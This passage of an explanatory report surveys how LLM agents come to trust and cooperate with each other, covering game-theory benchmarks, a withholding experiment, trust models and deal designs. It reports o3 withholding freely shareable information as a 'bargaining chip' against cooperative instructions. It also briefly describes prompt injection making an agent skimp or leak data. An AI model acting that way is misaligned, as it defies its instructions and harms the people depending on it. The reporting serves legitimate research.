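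Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the launch of that tool in April 2023, using 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Workers who had been the weakest at tailoring gained twice as much from the tool as the best. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the worker fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%. The correlation between contacts and workers' review scores rose by 5%, which suggests that employers turned instead to past records, which favour established workers over newcomers.

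Past records may be a poor replacement for written applications. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation on the platform, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that applications used to reveal. They simulated a market in which written applications convey nothing and employers see only prices and these characteristics. Employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage when competition shifted to price.

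These results come from a model rather than observed changes in hiring, and the simulated loss in total welfare was only 1%. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled or workers completed after the tool's launch. The two findings are compatible because the number of completed jobs could stay the same even if different workers did them.

Effort may still have some value. Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent more time editing AI drafts received more offers, although most submitted the drafts almost unchanged. In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) ran two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters placed more value on good letters written by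 people when they learned that applicants were using AI.

That response requires a way to tell the two kinds of letter apart, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo recommend developing. They also recommend wider access to institutions that can vouch for people. They expect the greatest harm to people without such backing, such as a student in a poor country who once could have impressed a distant professor with a thoughtful email. They accept that losing a signal can be a benefit when the signal was mostly waste. Language models have less effect on signals that rely on spending money, because giving up 5 costs the same with or without a model.

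### Similarity among LLM agents

LLM agents may have another reason to trust a stranger. Many agents run on the same few models, so the stranger may make decisions the same way they do. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma are sure to make the same choice, they will either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each.

Whether this is a good reason to cooperate is controversial. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Under causal decision theory, it disregards any correlation that its choice does not cause, and so it defects. An agent that accepts the evidential argument also needs to know how similar the other player is. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability p and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2p on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if p is above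 50%. If the other player instead makes the opposite choice with probability 1 − p, defecting earns p + 3(1 − p) on average, and cooperating is better only if p is above 75%.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a similarity score from 0% to 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma, with ten trials at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning mostly presented cooperation as the way to maximise their own payoff.

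The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. GPT-4o chose unpredictably throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated at the highest scores.

The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources ranged from tests of moral judgement and decision theory to comparisons of random coin tosses and die rolls, which have no bearing on how anyone will play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the source was random. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded the random scores, though they still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Humans can make a similar mistake, and Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

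Similarity scores based on real behaviour also depended heavily on how the researchers obtained them. When they measured how often two models gave the same answers to very difficult academic questions, the scores were low and the models nearly always defected, earning an average of 1.02. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning on the same questions and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and earned 1.62. Tewolde concludes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents tend to overestimate their similarity to other models.

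A similarity score is cheap talk if players can simply claim it. A defector could claim to be 95% similar to a model that trusts such claims, and get 3 while the other player got 0. The score would be better evidence if it came from a test the defector could not influence, or if attestation showed that both players were running the same model with the same instructions. A test would also have to resemble the decision at hand, because two models can agree on moral dilemmas and still choose differently when one of them can gain by defecting.

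## The tools compared and combined

Researchers have mostly tested ways of sustaining cooperation one at a time, in one or two games. The CoopEval benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues compares repeated dealings, reputation, mediators and contracts in the same games with the same LLM agents.

### Four mechanisms on the same games

Six agents took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. Their instructions told them to maximise their own points. They played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier and three other games:

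- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two players each choose a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets 2 more than that number, and the other gets 2 less than it. Answering a 5 with a 4 therefore earns 6 instead of 5, and the same reasoning drives both players down to 2.
- **Public goods game:** Three players each keep 1 or contribute it. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides the total equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what it puts in. Each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
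- **Trust game:** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only the partner defects, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0. This game is the closest to the running example.

Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent history. A fuller version also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done. For mediation, each agent proposed a rule for choosing the actions of everyone who delegated to it. The agents voted on the proposals and then decided whether to delegate to the winning rule. They proposed and voted on contracts in the same way. Each contract listed payments between players that depended on their actions,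 and it took effect only if every player accepted it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. Take any equilibrium of the original game and any outcome that every player prefers to it. Each mechanism has an equilibrium with the payoffs of the better outcome, although repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. In every case, the players follow the better plan and return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this works as follows:

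- **Repetition:** A defector gains 1 at once. The other player then defects for at least the three rounds in which the defection stays visible, which costs the defector 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95.
- **Reputation:** A player that defects against a partner in good standing loses its own good standing. All its later partners defect against it, at an average cost of 4.
- **Mediation:** The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and staying out earns at most 1.
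- **Contract:** Each player that cooperates collects 2 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each keeps 2. A player that defects alone gets 3 − 2 = 1.

The results differed far more than the theorem would suggest. In the table, 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average | After selection |
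|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The agents made more than 50,000 decisions, but the researchers ran each combination of models only three times, so small differences between individual results mean little. The ranking also depends on the game. Contracts have the best average mainly because they did very well in the public goods game, while repetition did best in the trust game. Several models defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma even when they knew they would probably meet the same players again.

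Contracts and mediation needed only one agent to make a good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. Once they had accepted it, the best action was easy to see. Mediation did worse partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what has changed and what to do about it.

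Reputation requires more of an agent, which has to interpret a history and make predictions from it. In 58% of their reasoning under reputation, agents expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. If buyers behaved like this, a seller would gain by discarding even a good record. Results were worse with the fuller history, although the theorem's strategy for reputation needs that history to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

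The last column of the table shows the results of a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of each model and ran 1,000 steps of selection. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated at times. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured the models that cooperated with one another. No model learned during the simulation, so the gain came entirely from changes in each model's share. The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation, because an agent's payoff there does not come from a fixed pairing of models.

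The average payoff across agents can be high even when the split is unequal. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Both averages are imprecise, but they show that an agent can accept a contract that enforces cooperation and leaves it worse off.

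The benchmark covers only part of the problem of private information. Every player knew all the payoffs, contracts and mediators never failed, and the recorded actions were always accurate. In the running example, imperfect inspection alone more than doubled the penalty needed to deter skimping. The benchmark did not test proofs or attestation, which would have added little because the games contained no hidden facts to prove. Tewolde also cautions that the benchmark tested particular versions of each mechanism. A reputation system with an agreed rule for judging past conduct might have done better.

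### Withholding help that costs nothing

All these mechanisms are designed for agents that defect because they benefit from it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether LLM agents cooperate when they have nothing to gain by refusing. Ten copies of the same model worked together for 20 rounds. Each copy had two tasks at a time. Each task was worth $10,000 and required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who held each piece. Requests were free, and an agent that shared a piece kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

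A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting, sharing and submitting everything as soon as possible. To find out why the models fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. With automatic sharing, they only had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. In another test, the researchers spelled out the best policy, and in a fourth they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of 204 for six of the eight models.

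| Model | Original version | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

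The evidence of deliberate withholding is strongest for o3. About 39% of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. GPT-4.1 mini did badly for a different reason, since it struggled to complete tasks even when everyone shared information automatically.

The evidence for withholding is weaker for o3-mini, though Yadav and colleagues also count it among the models that withhold. In the original version, it answered 95% of requests truthfully, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when requests became automatic, so it may have handled those requests badly. Across the eight models, the researchers found no clear relationship between general capability and performance, so the results don't show that more capable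 models cooperate less. Newer models may behave differently.

The results for o3 matter for any tool that works only through incentives. The sender lost nothing by sharing, so in theory even a one-cent bonus should have made it share everything. A bonus worth a tenth of a task nearly tripled o3's output, but only to half of what was possible. Automatic sharing, which removed the option to withhold, raised it to 95%. A deposit just large enough to deter a perfectly rational seller may therefore fail with an LLM agent that misreads its situation. A designer can require a larger deposit or use a tool that removes the option to skimp.

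### What each tool can do

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort the ways AI agents can come to trust one another into six groups. A claim is an agent's description of itself, which is cheap talk. A brief is a credential, such as a certificate signed by an organisation that has examined the agent. Proof includes cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation. Stake means a deposit, and reputation means ratings and past records. Constraint means limits on what an agent can do, such as a spending cap or an isolated environment for running its code.

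Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. An honest seller's agent could then skimp on the work or leak data despite an excellent record. Losing a deposit would punish the seller afterwards, but that threat would not stop an agent that is no longer pursuing the seller's goals. A proof that the promised model ran would still be valid, so it would not reveal the attack. Constraints on the agent's actions would limit the damage whatever the agent was trying to do.

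Hu and Rong conclude that no single approach is enough. They would require proofs and deposits for actions that could do serious harm, use credentials to identify agents, and add reputation as further evidence. They base this on analysis of designs rather than experiments. They also group cryptographic proofs with attestation, although a stolen chip key defeats only attestation.

The following table compares the tools in more detail. It has no row for conditional promises because mediators, contracts and attested programs are all ways of making them.

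| Tool | What it establishes | Whom or what to trust | Cost | Works in a single deal? | What stays private | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Only what the sender has no reason to misstate | No one | Almost none | Yes, if interests overlap | Whatever the sender leaves out | Skimpers make the same claims |
| Costly signal | The sender's type | No one, but costs or gains must differ by type | The signal, often wasted | Yes | Everything but the type | It becomes cheap, or everyone sends it |
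| Credential | What an issuer found | The issuer | Low per use | Yes | Details of the examination | It is out of date or too general |
| Cryptographic proof | That a result follows from a fixed rule or model | The mathematics and the code | Low for simple rules, very high for large AI models | Yes, if payment depends on it | Rule, inputs and often the model | False inputs |
| Joint computation | A result based on everyone's inputs | Enough members not to collude | Many messages | Yes | Each agent's input | Collusion, false inputs, early quitting |
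| Attestation | Which program ran | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine | About 25–38% more time in one test | Yes, if payment depends on it | Data, and sometimes the program | Forged reports |
| Mediator | That decisions follow an agreed rule | The mediator | A fee | Yes | What agents tell only the mediator | Leaks or abuse of its position |
| Deposit or contract | That skimping does not pay | The judge of the work and the holder of the money | Tied-up money, wrongful penalties | Yes | The seller's type | Undetected skimping, collusion, faulty code |
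| Repeated dealings | That skimping would cost future business | No one | Lost trade after mistakes | No | Deals, from outsiders | A known last deal, poor monitoring |
| Ratings | How an agent has behaved | The raters and whoever controls names | Fees, worse terms for newcomers | Yes, if the seller expects other deals | Usually little | Fake ratings, new names |
| Constraint | An upper limit on the damage | Whoever enforces the limit | Lost opportunities | Yes | The agent's type and reasons | Harm within the limit, or escape from it |

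### How the tools complete one another

Most of the tools that work in a single deal depend on another tool. A proof needs a contract that makes payment depend on it, a contract needs evidence of the work, and ratings need names that are hard to replace.

The tools' technical properties also complement each other. Allen and colleagues explain that blockchains are built to stay available but do not keep data confidential by themselves. A TEE can keep data confidential, but the machine's owner can switch it off. Agents can therefore process secret data in a TEE while a blockchain holds the payment. Some systems already combine the two, and about half of the blocks on Ethereum come from systems that use trusted computing.

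Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe how an agent could combine many of these tools when it hires another agent. The authors work at Google DeepMind, and their framework is a proposal that they have not tested. A job would go through these stages:

1. The agents split the job into parts until each part is small and clear enough to check.
2. They agree on the checks and penalties in a contract. The buyer puts the payment into the contract, and the seller adds a deposit.
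3. If the job involves sensitive data, the seller proves by attestation that the agreed program is running in a TEE before the buyer sends anything.
4. The buyer checks the result itself, hires an auditor, asks for a cryptographic proof, or pays several agents to judge it and rewards those in the majority.
5. The contract pays the seller unless the buyer objects within a fixed period and puts up a matching deposit. A panel of people or AI agents settles disputes.
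6. The buyer signs a receipt, which becomes part of the seller's record. If an error comes to light after the money has gone, the seller's reputation still suffers.

New agents would face limits on the value of their deals and closer supervision until they built up a good record. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build such a record by accepting only easy jobs, and that a buyer could report false failures to ruin a competitor. They also recommend skipping most of the procedure for small, routine jobs, where it would cost more than the job is worth. Poorer users may have to do without careful checking if it is expensive, so Tomašev and colleagues propose a minimum standard for everyone and compulsory checks for tasks such as financial transactions.

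Adding tools helps less if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose a contract pays when it receives an attestation report, and a rating system counts every completed payment as a success. A seller that forges one report then gets the money and a better reputation. Registries such as ERC-8004 do not solve this by themselves. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends linking each claim to its own evidence, such as a payment record, a signed delivery receipt or the deposit of whoever checked the work.

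### One design for a small deal and a large one

The running example can apply to deals of very different sizes. In a small deal, the buyer pays $6 for one answer from a large AI model, and the seller saves $3 by skimping. In a large deal, the buyer pays $60,000 for 10,000 such answers under one contract, and the seller saves $30,000 by skimping.

For the small deal, a full proof would cost at least $164, so the agents need something cheaper. Suppose they meet in a market that charges the seller a 5% fee, or 30 cents. The market spends 25 cents of this on an automatic check, which catches half of all skimping and wrongly fails 2% of honest work. A seller that fails the check loses its deposit and, because the market bans it, its future business. With these error rates, as before, the seller delivers in full if these two losses together come to at least $6.25.

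An established seller that expects another deal with probability 0.9 has future business worth about $13, so it doesn't need to post a deposit. A newcomer has less to lose because it can come back under another name. The market therefore holds the buyer's $6 until the work is checked, and also asks the newcomer for a 25-cent deposit. If the work fails, the buyer gets the $6 back. This refund is safe because the market, rather than the buyer, judges the work.

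A skimper might buy from itself to look established. Once it no longer had to wait for its money, it would earn $4.70 per sale and make two sales on average before the market caught it, for a total of $9.40. If the market drops the deposit only after 32 deals, faking them costs at least $9.60 in fees, so the scheme loses money on average. A real seller that is about to leave the market can still skimp on its last deal, but the buyer loses only $6. In a normal deal between established agents, the buyer gains $4 and the seller $1.70.

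Future business worth $13 will not stop a seller from saving $30,000, so the large deal needs stronger protection:

1. An independent evaluator publishes the model's test results together with a commitment to its weights, so the buyer knows how good the promised model is.
2. The buyer pays $60,000 into a contract. The seller produces the answers and commits to its record of all 10,000 computations.
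3. A source of randomness that neither side controls picks 20 answers, and the seller proves that the promised model produced them.
4. The contract pays the seller if all 20 proofs arrive on time and are valid. Otherwise, it refunds the buyer.

Each proof costs about $200, or 50 times the $4 cost of an answer, so 20 proofs cost $4,000. If the seller skimps on a share s of the answers, the sample exposes it with probability 1 − (1 − s)²⁰, which is at least s. An exposed seller loses the $60,000 but saves up to $4,000 by not producing the proofs, so its net loss is at least $56,000. Skimping therefore costs the seller at least $56,000 × s on average and saves it $30,000 × s. If it skimped on a tenth of the answers, it would save $3,000 and lose about $49,000 on average. The seller needs no deposit of its own, and the wide margin gives some protection against an agent that judges its incentives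 badly.

The seller has to spend $40,000 before it gets paid. To reduce this amount, the agents can split the job into ten batches, with two proofs and a $6,000 payment for each batch. The seller then needs only about $4,000 at a time, plus the cost of two proofs, and skimping is still unprofitable in every batch.

If the buyer's questions are secret, the seller can also run the model in a TEE at a neutral cloud company. If this raised its costs by 25% to 38%, as in the safety filter tests described earlier, the seller would spend another $10,000 to $15,200 and keep only $800 to $6,000 of its original $20,000 profit unless the buyer paid more. The two tools protect against different failures. A forged attestation report could expose the buyer's questions, but the seller would still need valid proofs to get paid.

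No such proof exists if the $60,000 is for cleaning warehouses, so the agents need an inspector. If the inspector has the same error rates as the automatic check, the seller must stand to lose $62,500. This can be the $60,000 price, held by the contract, plus a $2,500 deposit from the seller. But the seller could bribe the inspector with nearly all of the $30,000 it would save by skimping, so the inspector must expect to lose more than that from its own deposit or future business if it lies.
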